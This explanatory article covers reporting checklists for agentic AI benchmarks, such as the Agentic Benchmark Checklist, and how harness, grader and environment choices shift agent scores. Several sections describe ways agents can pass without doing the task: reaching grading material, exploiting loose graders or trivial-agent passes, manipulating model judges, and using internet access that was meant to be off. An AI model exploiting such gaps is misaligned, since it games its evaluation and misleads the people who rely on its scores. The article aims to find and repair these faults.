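# Reporting checklists for agentic benchmarks and agent evaluation papers

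## What an agent score depends on and what a checklist asks authors to report

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task over several steps, using tools or acting in an environment such as a command line or a web browser. Researchers compare agents by running them on agentic benchmarks, which are fixed sets of multi-step tasks, each with an environment and a way of checking the result. Readers usually see only one percentage. In 2025 and 2026, several research groups proposed checklists of what authors should report about that percentage or the benchmark behind it, so that readers can judge what the percentage measures and whether they can compare it with another.

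One of these proposals, from *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* (Moghadasi and Ghaderi, 2026), grew out of a failed attempt to compare two reports, a paper and a blog post. Their scores on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of software repairs, differed by about ten percentage points, though both were for nominally the same model from the same provider. After an afternoon with both texts and the benchmark's code repository, the two researchers still weren't sure which report to cite. One team had run the model inside the official agent software and the other inside its own. The official software's version tag had also moved in the meantime, so "the official version" no longer identified a single program. Moghadasi and Ghaderi don't blame either team, but they object that neither publication gave readers enough information to decide whether the scores were comparable.

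### One task, from prompt to score

*SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) takes its tasks from GitHub, a site where programmers store code, report bugs ("issues") and propose changes ("pull requests"). It started with about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects and kept 2,294 that resolved an issue, changed the project's tests, and made at least one failing test pass. OpenAI then had 93 developers screen 1,699 of these tasks for unclear descriptions and unfair tests. It released SWE-bench Verified with 500 of the tasks that passed.

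OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) includes a good task from SymPy, a Python library for symbolic algebra. A user had reported that the function `kernS` crashes on the text `(2*x)/(x-1)` because the code uses a variable before assigning it a value. The agent gets this report and the project's files from before the fix, but not the fix itself or the tests.

A language model on its own only produces text, so another program has to put the bug report into a prompt, run the model's commands and return the results. That program is the harness, which many papers call the scaffold. In a simple harness, the model replies to the prompt with a command, such as one to open the file that contains `kernS`. The harness runs the command in the environment, here an isolated copy of the project, and sends back the output. The model then replies with another command, and the loop continues. In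 the small harness that *Notes on mini-swe-agent* (2025) describes, the loop ends when a command prints an agreed completion marker or the run reaches its limit on steps or cost. If a reply is badly formatted, the harness passes the error message back and the model gets another try. A stricter harness could end the run there, and the same model would then fail a task that it might have solved.

This is why Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* treats an evaluation of "an agent" as an evaluation of harness and model together.

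After the loop ends, a grader, which can be code or another model, determines whether the agent solved the task. In SWE-bench the grader is code that runs two groups of tests on the edited files. The "fail-to-pass" tests fail on the broken code and should pass once the bug is fixed; the one for this bug checks that `kernS("(2*x)/(x-1)")` returns the expression `2*x/(x-1)`. The "pass-to-pass" tests check that the edit hasn't broken anything else. The task counts as solved only if every test in both groups passes.

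A rollout is one attempt at one task, from start to finish, and the rollout record contains its saved actions, observations, tool calls, timings and errors. The evaluator does the same for the other tasks, then applies a reporting rule, which turns the set of rollouts into a published score. SWE-bench's basic rule is to report the percentage of tasks solved.

### Where an unreported choice changes the number

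Before any rollout, evaluators choose which tasks to run, and not everyone runs all 500. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs its own evaluations, uses 484 because the other 16 don't run reliably on its machines. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, the published result for GPT-5 covers 477 tasks and the one for Claude 3.7 Sonnet covers 489. The choice of tasks probably matters little here. Leaving out Epoch AI's 16 tasks would move GPT-5 Mini from 59.9% to 59.8% on another leaderboard, and could change a score by at most 3.2 points.

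Less obvious details of the prompt can also affect the score. Epoch AI tells the model not to modify the tests, because the result is graded with the project's original tests. Without that warning, a model might reasonably rename a method, update the tests to match, and then fail the original tests.

Tools, context management and stopping rules are also part of the harness, and their effect on scores can be large. An Epoch AI newsletter post on the difficulties of benchmarking reports that switching the harness changed SWE-bench Verified scores by up to 11 points for GPT-5 and 15 for Kimi K2 Thinking. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, cite a similar case on SWE-bench Pro, a later, similar benchmark. Claude Opus 4.5 solved 45.9% of tasks in a standardised harness and 55.4% in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding product. The scores of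 six leading models in the standardised harness spanned only 4.9 points. Zhang and colleagues conclude that on long tasks the harness often matters more than the choice among comparable models. These figures show that changing the harness alone can shift a score by about ten points, but they don't establish how often it matters more than the model, because public leaderboards are not a random sample of harnesses.

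A model's name does not fully identify what the evaluator queried. Providers can silently point the same name at a newer model, so Moghadasi and Ghaderi want authors to report the date of the run. The score can also depend on the programming interface used to reach the model. MiniMax, a model developer, reported a 23-point difference on τ-bench, a benchmark of customer-service tasks, between its own interface and the standard one.

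An agent's score also depends on the machine it runs on. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) tested one Claude model in one harness on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, and varied only the computing resources. The score was 6 points higher with no cap than with strict limits. Under strict limits, a brief spike in memory use could kill a run. With generous limits, the agent could also install large packages and try methods that need more resources. On SWE-bench, five times the memory added only 1.54 points.

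An agent's score can depend more on whether it can look up the answer than on whether it has memorized it. The human fix may be in the repository's stored history or on the web. When Cursor, which sells a coding tool and has its own model, sealed the history and restricted internet access on SWE-bench Pro, the score of Claude Opus 4.8 Max fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and the score of Cursor's model fell from 74.7% to 54.0%. Two evaluations could easily differ in the access they give agents without either report mentioning it.

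Even with all of this fixed, scores vary by chance. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 rollouts on SWE-bench Verified with three models and two harnesses. A score based on one attempt per task varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which run they picked.

The last choice is the reporting rule. Suppose an agent solves 300 of 500 tasks, and 25 of the other rollouts crash because a server went down. If the evaluator counts the crashes as failures, the score is 60.0%. If the evaluator drops them, it is 63.2%. Neither rule is dishonest, but a reader who sees only the percentage can't convert one score into the other. *Rollout Cards* (Masters, Liu and Albrecht, 2026) tested such choices on saved outputs from several benchmarks and found that they moved scores by as much as 20.9 points. On τ-bench, changing only the grader reversed the ranking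 of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

These figures come from different models and benchmarks, and most are maxima, so they can't meaningfully be added up. The known difference in harness is enough to explain the ten-point gap between the two reports that puzzled Moghadasi and Ghaderi, but it may not be the right explanation. Sampling, task selection or error handling could have contributed, and how much each factor mattered can't be determined from the published texts.

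### The benchmark, the run and the paper

Even a perfect description of both runs, including the harness, would not reveal some faults in the benchmark itself. One task in the original SWE-bench, from the machine-learning library scikit-learn, is based on a report that the software ignores a certain parameter. The hidden test requires a deprecation warning with the exact wording that the project's developers had settled on in a discussion the agent can't see. An agent could therefore fix the behaviour sensibly and still fail the test.

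Human screening reduced such faults but did not eliminate them. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that engineers reviewed 138 tasks that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently, and found material flaws in 59.4%. These were the hard cases, so that rate doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, but the flawed tasks alone make up about 16% of it (82 of 500). *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025) had estimated 5% to 10%. OpenAI also found that every frontier model it tested could reproduce parts of some tasks or their solutions from memory. It stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and recommended SWE-bench Pro. OpenAI's later audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, estimated that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro were also broken.

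A benchmark checklist therefore has to establish whether the benchmark is a good measure. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) presents the main one for agents, the Agentic Benchmark Checklist (ABC), which is written for people who build or use agentic benchmarks. BetterBench is a scheme for scoring AI benchmarks in general.

A checklist for a run records what the evaluator executed. Moghadasi and Ghaderi propose a run manifest, a structured file with five groups of fields covering the benchmark version, harness, model settings, cost and failures. Zhang and colleagues propose a disclosure standard for the harness. The rollout card of Masters and colleagues goes further by packaging the rollout records themselves with the reporting rules applied to them.

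A paper checklist, such as a conference form, records what authors declare about their work as a whole. Moghadasi and Ghaderi class one of these, the ML Reproducibility Checklist, as a description of a training run because it covers matters such as random seeds and hardware. Its content fits that description, but authors answer it for the whole paper. A paper may contain many runs on several benchmarks, so one "yes" can hide a run for which the answer is no.

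| Checklist | What it describes | Who fills it in | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABC, by Zhu and colleagues | Benchmark | Its developers, or users assessing it | During development, or before relying on its scores |
| BetterBench | Benchmark | Assessors | After release |
| Run manifest, by Moghadasi and Ghaderi | Run | The evaluator, or code added to the harness | At the end of each run |
| Harness disclosure, by Zhang and colleagues | Run (harness) | Whoever publishes the score | With the score |
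| Rollout card, by Masters and colleagues | Run, including its rollout records | The evaluator | When publishing the score |
| ML Reproducibility Checklist and similar conference forms | Paper | The authors | At submission |

Mixing up these levels produces odd scores. Moghadasi and Ghaderi used their run fields to score papers that introduce benchmarks, and gave the original SWE-bench paper zero for its harness. That paper had no agent to describe, because Jimenez and colleagues gave each model retrieved files and had it write a patch in one go. The best model, Claude 2, solved 1.96% of the tasks. Moghadasi and Ghaderi also credit the paper with introducing the SWE-agent harness, but the SWE-bench website lists SWE-agent as follow-up work. They considered marking the harness field "not applicable" and acknowledge that another auditor might have done so.

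None of these checklists can show that an experiment was sound, because a completed checklist shows only that information was reported. Moghadasi and Ghaderi acknowledge this limit explicitly. A paper could earn full marks on their checklist with the wrong benchmark, a poor baseline and a model that had trained on the answers. Their validation program checks that the required fields are present and of the right type, so it would accept a sampling temperature of 999, which is far outside any usable range. Conversely, a paper that scores 0.20 may report careful work whose details were never written down.

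The ABC comes closest to an exception, because some of its items require developers to test the benchmark itself, which can expose faults. The completed form is still the developers' own account. *Automating ML for Science* (2026), which introduces a benchmark where agents try to improve on published machine-learning results, includes ABC answers in its appendix. It reports that the agent is isolated from the held-out test data and names the lack of a human-researcher baseline as its main gap. These answers help readers decide what to check, but readers need the released code and the rollouts to find out whether the isolation holds.

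## How the Agentic Benchmark Checklist was derived from flawed benchmarks

Many items in the ABC respond to a flaw in a particular benchmark. Zhu and colleagues collected agentic benchmarks that AI companies cited in their model announcements, then studied what had failed in them and what their developers had done well. From this they wrote 43 items: 10 on the tasks, 20 on the grading and 13 on what developers should report. They then used the checklist to score ten of the same benchmarks.

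### Task validity and outcome validity

A benchmark has task validity if an agent can solve its tasks if and only if the agent has the ability that the developers want to measure. It has outcome validity if the grader reports success if and only if the agent solved the task. Put together, the two conditions form a chain:

agent has the ability ⟺ agent solves the task ⟺ grader reports success

A published score counts only the tasks that the benchmark's grader marks as passed. Readers want to know whether the agent has the capability the benchmark is meant to test. They can infer this from the score only if success on the tasks depends on that capability and the grader correctly identifies success.

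An agent might use a shortcut to solve a task without having the ability it is meant to test, or it might have the ability and still find the task impossible. WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on copies of real websites, had the second problem when a site's limit on requests stopped agents from finishing their tasks.

Graders can also accept wrong answers and reject reasonable ones. One task in the original SWE-bench concerns seaborn, a Python plotting library that mishandled missing values when fitting a curve to x and y. An IBM agent wrote a patch that drops missing values from each column separately, so the code raises an error whenever one column has more missing values than the other. The patch still passes because the test removes x and y from the same rows. In BIRD, where agents turn questions into database queries, the grader can reject a sensible answer because it compares results with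 those of a single reference query. For a question about the country with the smallest population, one reasonable query returns every country tied for last place and another returns just one of them.

A multiple-choice test is much less exposed to these problems because the grader only has to compare the model's chosen letter with the answer key. An agent needs an environment to act in, so developers have to build a working airline database, website or operating system, and any part of it can break, go out of date or let the agent pass without doing the task. Grading is also harder. The agent produces a code change, a paragraph of text or an altered database, and many different versions may be correct, so developers need a program or another language model to judge the result.

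The line between task validity and outcome validity is not always clear. In one τ-bench task, a customer asks for a refund on a non-refundable ticket. The agent should look up the ticket, apply the airline's rules and refuse. The grader checks that the database hasn't changed, so an agent that returns an empty reply also passes. Zhu and colleagues introduce this as a failure of task validity, because the agent succeeds without knowing any rules. One could also blame the grader for not checking that the agent refused. The items they later list as violated are outcome-validity items, and they give τ-bench full marks on task validity in their score sheet. The distinction helps with finding faults, but I would not put much weight on counts of how many benchmarks fail each condition.

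### From 78 benchmarks to 43 items

Zhu and colleagues started from the announcements and technical reports of eight companies: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek and Amazon. They listed the benchmarks these sources cited for models released between January 2024 and March 2025, then added benchmarks that had won awards at academic venues. KernelBench, where agents write fast code for graphics chips, was included because it had won such an award. The list had 78 entries.

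They then kept the agentic ones, those whose tasks require reasoning over several steps or running commands. This test is loose, since MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, passes it but AIME, a mathematics contest, does not. Zhu and colleagues count 25 benchmarks as agentic but list 17 for study, and they don't explain why the other eight are missing. Of the 17, eight are about software engineering.

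Alongside these benchmarks, they read evaluation frameworks, published reports of benchmark faults and work on software testing. They name four sources for the items: their own experience of building benchmarks, good practice in existing ones, known failures, and advice from fields whose methods are used in grading. Their table of sources gives a good-practice example for 29 items, a known failure for 18 and advice from another field for nine, and some items have more than one of these. The table has no column for their own experience, but it shows where they cite benchmarks that some of them helped build. For the item on handling outages of external services, for example, they cite a problem in their own CVE-Bench.

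Three items show how different the routes were:

- **Keep the agent away from the answers.** This item has a good example and a bad one. Cybench, a set of cybersecurity challenges, keeps the answers in a separate container that the agent can't reach directly. SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, left its grading material within the agent's reach.
- **Measure the quality of the tests.** Developers should use an objective metric such as code coverage, the share of a program that the tests actually execute. Zhu and colleagues found no agentic benchmark to cite for this and took it from a 1997 survey of software testing.
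- **Report the score of a trivial agent.** This comes from the τ-bench failure. If the developers had published the score of an agent that does nothing, readers would have seen the problem immediately.

The item on statistical significance also does not come from an agentic benchmark. Zhu and colleagues trace it to BetterBench and a paper on comparing classifiers. However, they scored MLE-bench, one of the 17, as meeting it, so they could have cited at least one precedent. The other nine benchmarks they scored did not report statistical significance.

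### What the ten assessments found

Zhu and colleagues assessed ten open-source benchmarks. They favoured popular ones when choosing and covered the main kinds of agent ability. The project's website, *Establishing Best Practices for Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues), lists the percentage of applicable checklist items that each benchmark met.

| Benchmark | What agents do | Outcome validity | Task validity | Reporting |
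|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| MLE-bench | Enter past machine-learning contests | 100 | 90 | 92 |
| Cybench | Solve cybersecurity challenges | 100 | 100 | 69 |
| GAIA | Answer questions as a general assistant | 100 | 60 | 54 |
| τ-bench | Serve customers under company rules | 50 | 100 | 46 |
| OSWorld | Operate a desktop computer | 67 | 80 | 46 |
| SWE-Lancer | Do freelance programming jobs | 50 | 80 | 54 |
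| SWE-bench Verified | Repair software bugs | 50 | 100 | 31 |
| BIRD | Write database queries | 50 | 60 | 46 |
| WebArena | Carry out tasks on websites | 50 | 40 | 46 |
| KernelBench | Write code for graphics chips | 0 | 80 | 54 |

Seven of the ten benchmarks have flaws in task validity, seven have flaws in outcome validity, and all ten have gaps in reporting. These counts include any benchmark that missed even one item, so they mix serious faults with small ones. MLE-bench is among the seven with task-validity flaws only because its prompt doesn't state the versions of tools such as Python. SWE-Lancer is in the same group because an agent could get a perfect score without doing any of the work.

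### How large the errors were

You can't tell from a missed checklist item how far a benchmark's scores are off, so Zhu and colleagues tried to measure the effect of the faults they found. The resulting percentages measure quite different things, even though they look comparable.

Zhu and colleagues tested τ-bench with an agent that returns immediately without doing anything. It passed 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the retail tasks, which are the shares of tasks with no permissible solution. A GPT-4o-based agent had scored 35% on the airline tasks, less than the agent that did nothing. A second trivial agent, which outputs the whole database, reached 40% and 9.6%, because a few more tasks only check whether the reply contains a certain piece of text. The 38% is a baseline that an agent can reach without doing any work. Zhu and colleagues call it an overestimate of performance, but published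 scores were not necessarily 38 points too high, because an agent that looks up a ticket and properly refuses a refund also earns its pass.

KernelBench's grader runs the agent's code and a reference program on random inputs and compares the results. It varied the inputs' values but not their shape or memory layout, so code that fails on other shapes or layouts could pass. Zhu and colleagues sampled three generated programs for each task in the benchmark's first level and had OpenAI's o3-mini look for flaws and write tests to expose them. They checked the tests by hand, then applied them to a larger set of programs that another team's system had generated. The share of correct programs was 31 percentage points lower than the original grader had reported. This is the most convincing of the measurements because it regrades real output, though all of that output came from one system.

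**WebArena, 1.4% to 5.2%.** The errors come from loose text matching and the use of a language model as a judge. One task asks how long it takes to walk from MIT to Harvard and then drive to the airport. The judge accepted an agent's answer of 45 minutes for the walk and 8 for the drive, although the reference answer is 63 minutes in total. Zhu and colleagues also found that an idle agent passes about 4.4% of the tasks, but they don't explain how they calculated the full range. Their blog post, *AI Agent Benchmarks are Broken*, gives the lower end as 1.6%.

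Some OSWorld tasks use live websites, and the grader looks for particular elements on the page. After the benchmark's release, changes to the sites' layouts, addresses and functions broke 13 of the 46 tasks in the Chrome browser section. Zhu and colleagues report that this lowered the score of UI-TARS, then the best open-source agent on the benchmark, by 28 points. But 13 out of 46 is 28%, so the loss can be that large only if the agent would have solved every broken task. It is safer to treat 28 points as the most an agent could lose in that section. The effect on the whole benchmark is smaller.

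For SWE-bench Verified, the checklist paper relies on an earlier study, UTBoost, with which it shares two authors. UTBoost added tests and found patches that had passed without fixing the bug. Correcting for this lowers average scores by only about two points but changes 24% of the top 50 places on the leaderboard. Small grading errors can reorder agents when many of them score within a few points of each other.

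### CVE-Bench and later repairs

Zhu and colleagues also used the checklist to repair their own benchmark, CVE-Bench, which tests whether agents can exploit real vulnerabilities in isolated copies of web applications. *CVE-Bench v2.0*, by Zhu, Kellermann and Kang, describes two main changes.

In nine tasks, the grader had counted an attack as successful if there was a sign that the agent had attempted it. The agent now has to return data that it could get only by succeeding. Success rates fell by up to 32.5 points, hence the claim that the ABC cut overestimation by 33 points. In three other tasks, agents could reach the target without going through the application they were supposed to attack. The developers noticed this because an agent based on GPT-4o, a relatively weak model, kept passing a hard task. Closing that route lowered success rates by up to 10 points.

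The 33-point figure presumably refers to the nine affected tasks, because it can't be the change in the benchmark's overall score. *The CVE-Bench Grader Gap* (Bulanek, 2026) reports that CVE-Bench has 40 targets, so nine tasks make up 22.5% of it, and regrading them can't move the overall score by more than 22.5 points. It is also unclear how much credit individual checklist items deserve, because for each of the two fixes, the ABC paper and the release post credit different items. Perhaps the checklist helped mainly by making the developers look closely at the benchmark.

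The developers also made smaller repairs in the new version. They corrected two tasks that had counted a failed login as a success and removed timing faults that made results vary between runs. They also replaced fixed secrets, which future models might have seen in training, with newly generated ones. Problems may remain. Bulanek, who runs a security company, reports runs in which the grader crashed and the harness recorded a failed attack. That would also be an outcome-validity fault, since an agent could succeed and get no credit.

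SWE-bench Verified is the most clearly retired of the ten assessed benchmarks. OpenAI stopped reporting its scores in 2026, although other groups can still run it. Zhu and colleagues warn that their findings describe each benchmark as it was when they examined it, so readers should check the current version before repeating the percentages above.

### How two earlier checklists came about

The Agentic Benchmark Checklist (ABC) is based largely on failures in existing benchmarks. Two earlier checklists started from literature and interviews, and used benchmarks mainly to assess how well developers complied.

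To develop the 2024 checklist *BetterBench*, Reuel, Hardy and colleagues reviewed work on benchmarking in AI and other fields and interviewed more than 20 policymakers, developers, users and researchers. They kept 46 criteria that benchmark developers control and that both the authors and the interviewees agreed on. Three authors first scored the same benchmark separately to find ambiguous wording in the criteria. At least two authors then reviewed each of 24 benchmarks and had to agree on the score. They found that 14 of the 24 had neither repeated evaluations of the same model nor reported the uncertainty of their results.

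This procedure favours criteria that an outsider can verify from documents. Reuel and colleagues did not score resistance to gaming, listing it instead among considerations that depend on context or are hard to verify. They also say that judging whether a benchmark measures its intended concept would take experts in the field. The ABC's validity items address both questions, and answering them often means running the benchmark's code.

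HOW2BENCH is a checklist of 55 criteria for code benchmarks. In *How Should We Build A Benchmark?*, Cao, Chan and colleagues (2025) drafted criteria from the literature and brainstorming, then revised them through interviews with model developers and benchmark builders. After settling on these, they surveyed 274 code benchmarks, studied 30 of them closely and sent a questionnaire to 49 people. Nearly 70% of the benchmarks had no quality checks on their data, and only 8.7% considered code coverage when using tests as graders. *Position*, a revised version of the paper, extends the survey to 572 benchmarks.

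The ABC's sample of 17 benchmarks is much smaller than the 445 reviewed for *Measuring what Matters* (2025), which presents a checklist on whether benchmarks measure what they are supposed to. However, a survey of hundreds of papers mostly shows what developers wrote down. Nobody would have learned from the τ-bench paper alone that an agent that does nothing passes 38% of the airline tasks. Zhu and colleagues covered fewer benchmarks so that they could run them, which seems a reasonable trade for a checklist about faults that papers don't mention.

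### A small sample, scored by the checklist's authors

Zhu and colleagues picked benchmarks because companies used them or because they had won prizes, so "seven out of ten" is not an estimate for agentic benchmarks in general. Popular benchmarks may have more careful developers than obscure ones, or more people may have looked for faults in them. Zhu and colleagues also acknowledge that their checklist may be incomplete because it draws on 17 benchmarks from a 15-month window.

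A more serious problem is that the ABC was tested on the same benchmarks its items came from. The τ-bench failure led to the item on trivial agents, and τ-bench then failed that item. Cybench provided good examples for several task-validity items and then got full marks on task validity. Some of the ABC's authors also helped create Cybench. The individual faults are still real, since anyone can rerun an idle agent, but the assessment can't show how well the checklist finds faults its authors didn't already know about.

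Unlike Reuel and colleagues, Zhu and colleagues do not report that a second person scored each benchmark independently. Some of their judgements also conflict. For example, they fault WebArena in their findings for using a language-model judge without validating it, but in their score sheet they credit WebArena with a quantitative evaluation of that judge.

Later work by other groups provides a better test of the checklist. SWE-bench Verified received a full score for task validity, partly because every task has a known human fix, but OpenAI's 2026 audit found many of the benchmark's hard tasks materially flawed. A known human fix doesn't guarantee that an agent can find one that passes the tests.

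In April 2026, a team at Berkeley scored about 100% on six agentic benchmarks, 98% on GAIA and 73% on OSWorld without solving any tasks (Buntz, 2026, *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks*). The team also proposed its own checklist. A month later, *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (2026) presented a tool for finding such weaknesses. The tool found at least one major flaw in each of ten benchmarks.

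GAIA is a difficult case for the ABC. Zhu and colleagues had given it full marks on outcome validity and recorded no vulnerabilities in its implementation. The task-validity items it missed concerned tool versions, request limits, error handling and the lack of an automatic reference solver, not cheating. The ABC does contain items on isolation and vulnerabilities, so the problem was probably not a missing question. Someone who sets out to break the benchmark may succeed even after an assessor has read the code, seen nothing wrong and honestly recorded a pass.

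## Filling in and scoring the Agentic Benchmark Checklist

Authors rarely have to answer all 43 items of the ABC. The task-validity and reporting items apply to every benchmark, but each outcome-validity item applies only to a particular grading method, so authors skip the items for methods they don't use. Across the ten benchmarks that Zhu and colleagues assessed, the number of applicable items ranged from 24 (MLE-bench) to 33 (WebArena).

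Item numbering is inconsistent, which matters when citing an item. The first release, UIUC Kang Lab's *Agentic Benchmark Checklist v1*, numbers outcome validity as I, task validity as II and reporting as III, while the paper uses O, T and R. The paper's score sheets also number the two items on end-to-end testing O.f.2 and O.f.3, but its figure numbers them O.f.1 and O.f.2. The figures are the better reference because they give the wording of the items.

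Published answers to the checklist vary in form. *TreasuryQA Bench* (Tambi, Shayegan and colleagues, 2026), which tests agents on questions about scanned US Treasury records, answers each item with yes, partly or no and gives the evidence or describes the gap. *Automating ML for Science* answers in two paragraphs of prose. *BankerToolBench* (2026), a benchmark of investment-banking work, states that it satisfies all relevant criteria and gives details on a few of them. Reviewers will find the item-by-item form most useful because it shows which items the authors considered irrelevant.

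### What the task-validity items protect against

Some agents fail for reasons unrelated to their ability. To prevent this, developers should state the versions of tools such as Python (T.1), keep external services available (T.2), stop the evaluation or handle the error if a service goes down (T.3), and freeze the setup (T.6). OSWorld failed T.6 because it relied on live web pages. To give agents a realistic cloud drive, Tambi and colleagues built a copy of Dropbox from recordings of the real service and started every attempt with a fresh copy. Developers can't freeze everything when a task requires looking things up on the live web. For such tasks, *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends dating each task and logging the sources that agents retrieve.

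Other agents find the answer instead of working it out. Developers should therefore clear leftover data between runs (T.4) and keep the agent away from the reference answers (T.5). Isolation can fail even when developers try to ensure it. Tambi and colleagues turned off web search, but the agents' command line could still reach the internet. They examined the 27 passing attempts in which an agent had contacted an outside site, found that the agent had used outside figures in 13 of them, and counted those 13 as failures.

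T.7 to T.9 protect against wrong answer keys and impossible tasks. Developers should verify the reference answers (T.7), confirm that each task has a solution (T.8) and include an oracle solver, a program that solves every task (T.9). In TreasuryQA Bench, a program computes each answer from the source documents. A check of the scans showed that in 7 of the 70 tasks the printed figure disagreed with the totals in its table, so the developers based those answers on the totals. For T.9, Zhu and colleagues also accepted existing solutions, such as the human fixes in SWE-bench Verified. Developers can give better evidence by running the solutions through the grader. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of multi-stage data analysis, reports that every reference solution scores 1.000 and an agent that does nothing scores 0.000.

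Under T.10, the implementation should have no vulnerability that lets an agent pass without completing the task. Nobody can prove this for a complicated benchmark, so developers have to show that they looked for vulnerabilities. Zhu and colleagues recommend running pilots and examining odd results closely. Tasks may be impossible if agents keep failing easy ones, and there may be a shortcut if agents succeed only on hard ones. *Automating ML for Science* describes a pilot study on unmodified code repositories that exposed shortcuts, which its developers then closed. Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*, built scanners that look for some of these flaws automatically.

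### Outcome validity depends on the grader

To find the outcome items that apply, authors need to list every method their grader uses to award a pass.

| Grading method | Items | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing the reply with a reference text | O.a.1–2 | The grader rejects a correct answer because of different or extra words |
| Searching the reply for a reference text | O.b.1–3 | The grader accepts a negated answer, a list of all possible answers or a lucky guess |
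| Asking a language model to judge | O.c.1–2 | The judge is inaccurate or inconsistent, or the agent manipulates it |
| Running unit or end-to-end tests | O.d.1–2 | The tests are wrong or cover too little |
| Running code on random inputs (fuzz testing) | O.e.1–3 | The inputs miss edge cases or don't affect the output |
| Testing a whole user workflow (end-to-end testing) | O.f.1–2 | The tests skip relevant code or give different results each time |
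| Checking the final state of the environment | O.g.1–3 | The grader misses a valid solution or a harmful side effect, or accepts a trivial change |
| Matching the final answer of a reasoning task | O.h.1–2 | The grader expects a format that the task doesn't state, or guessing works |
| Measuring quality, such as a contest ranking | O.i.1 | The agent raises the metric without doing the task |

O.e.3 requires test inputs that affect the output. For example, the function relu returns zero for every negative number, so a test with only negative inputs can't distinguish a correct implementation from a program that always returns zero.

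O.c.1 requires evidence that a language-model judge is accurate and consistent and agrees with people. Tambi and colleagues found that a judge passed 32 wrong answers even though it had the answer keys. Most of those answers were off by one digit, so they switched to a Python program that checks whether an answer falls within an accepted range. *BankerToolBench* keeps its automated verifier and reports that it matched human grades more consistently than a second human grader did, which is good evidence for work where experts disagree about quality.

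Some items are hard to judge by reading a benchmark's documentation. Under O.g.1, the grader should recognise every final state a successful agent could reach. Zhu and colleagues gave OSWorld a pass on this item because its developers had verified the expected states. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* later found that the grader missed eight OSWorld solutions that took a valid alternative path.

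### The 13 reporting items

Developers can't remove every fault from a benchmark, so the reporting items cover what readers need to know to interpret the scores despite the remaining faults. Zhu and colleagues illustrate these items with a rewritten report on BIRD, a benchmark of database queries. The original BIRD paper met six of the 13 items, and the rewritten report is meant to meet all of them.

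R.1 requires developers to release at least part of the benchmark. R.2 requires an open-source evaluation harness, meaning the code for running and grading the tasks. The BIRD example meets both by linking to its data and code. Of the ten benchmarks, only GAIA did not meet R.2.

For R.3, developers need a safeguard against contamination, the leakage of test material into a model's training data. BIRD has a private test set, and people can ask to have their agents evaluated on it. MLE-bench got its point for experiments that measured contamination and plagiarism. Private tasks make a benchmark somewhat less open, because outsiders can't check them. Tambi and colleagues publish only three of their 70 tasks with answers. *BankerToolBench*'s developers built public and private tasks the same way, so they can compare results on the two sets for signs of overfitting.

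R.4 requires measures or plans to keep updating the tasks. The BIRD example meets it with a promise to update the databases and questions. Only MLE-bench earned this point, although it sounds easy to earn.

For R.5, developers explain which ability they want to measure and how the tasks measure it. In the BIRD example, the ability is translating plain-language questions into database queries. Agents get a question, the database's structure and some background knowledge, and they succeed if their query returns the correct answer. For R.6, developers state whether the benchmark evaluates a model or an agent framework. The BIRD example's answer is "both", which doesn't help leaderboard readers much unless each entry also names the framework. All ten benchmarks passed R.5 and R.6.

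R.7 requires a description of what developers did to prevent, find and correct flaws. The BIRD example lists two problems, wrong reference queries written by human annotators and ties between rows. It then reports that 11.65% of the reference queries were wrong in a check of 500 random tasks, a figure Zhu and colleagues took from Arcwise's corrections to BIRD.

R.8 requires a discussion of how the remaining flaws could affect results. In the BIRD example, the discussion is a sentence explaining that wrong reference queries can distort success rates and rankings. R.9 requires an estimate of the size of that effect. Zhu and colleagues scored these items leniently, giving KernelBench the points for R.7, R.8 and R.9 while noting each time that its efforts or analyses were "not sufficient".

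R.10 requires a measure of statistical significance, such as confidence intervals. Tambi and colleagues report a score of 64.8% for the top-scoring agent, Claude Opus 5.5, with an interval of 55.7% to 73.3%. Gemini 4 Argon is second at 60.0%, with an interval of 50.0% to 70.0%. They also tested the differences and found that no agent scored significantly higher than the one ranked just below it. Readers who saw only the scores might have thought the order was settled.

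R.11 requires guidance on interpreting scores when the evaluation has flaws. The BIRD example advises readers to consider the confidence interval as well as the success rate when choosing a model. More specific advice would be better. OSWorld, for instance, could list the tasks that no longer work because a website has changed.

R.12 requires results from a non-AI baseline, usually human experts. The BIRD example reports 92.96% for a database expert. A number like this earns the point, but readers also need to know who the experts were and how they worked. *ABC-Bench* (2026), a biosecurity benchmark unrelated to the checklist, reports both. Its developers recruited biologists with a PhD or equivalent industry experience, gave them at most five hours per task and paid them $200 for each task they finished. The developers also used screenshots and comparisons with AI-written answers to check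 that nobody had used AI.

R.13 requires reporting the score of a trivial agent, and the BIRD example reports 0% for one that does nothing. The software in *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026) performs a similar test by running the grader before the agent acts and excluding any starting state in which the task already counts as solved. *BankerToolBench* argues that an idle agent must score zero because it produces no files, which is plausible, but a test would be more convincing. Trying more than one trivial agent also helps, since on τ-bench an agent that output the whole database scored slightly higher than an idle one.

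### The correction in the BIRD example

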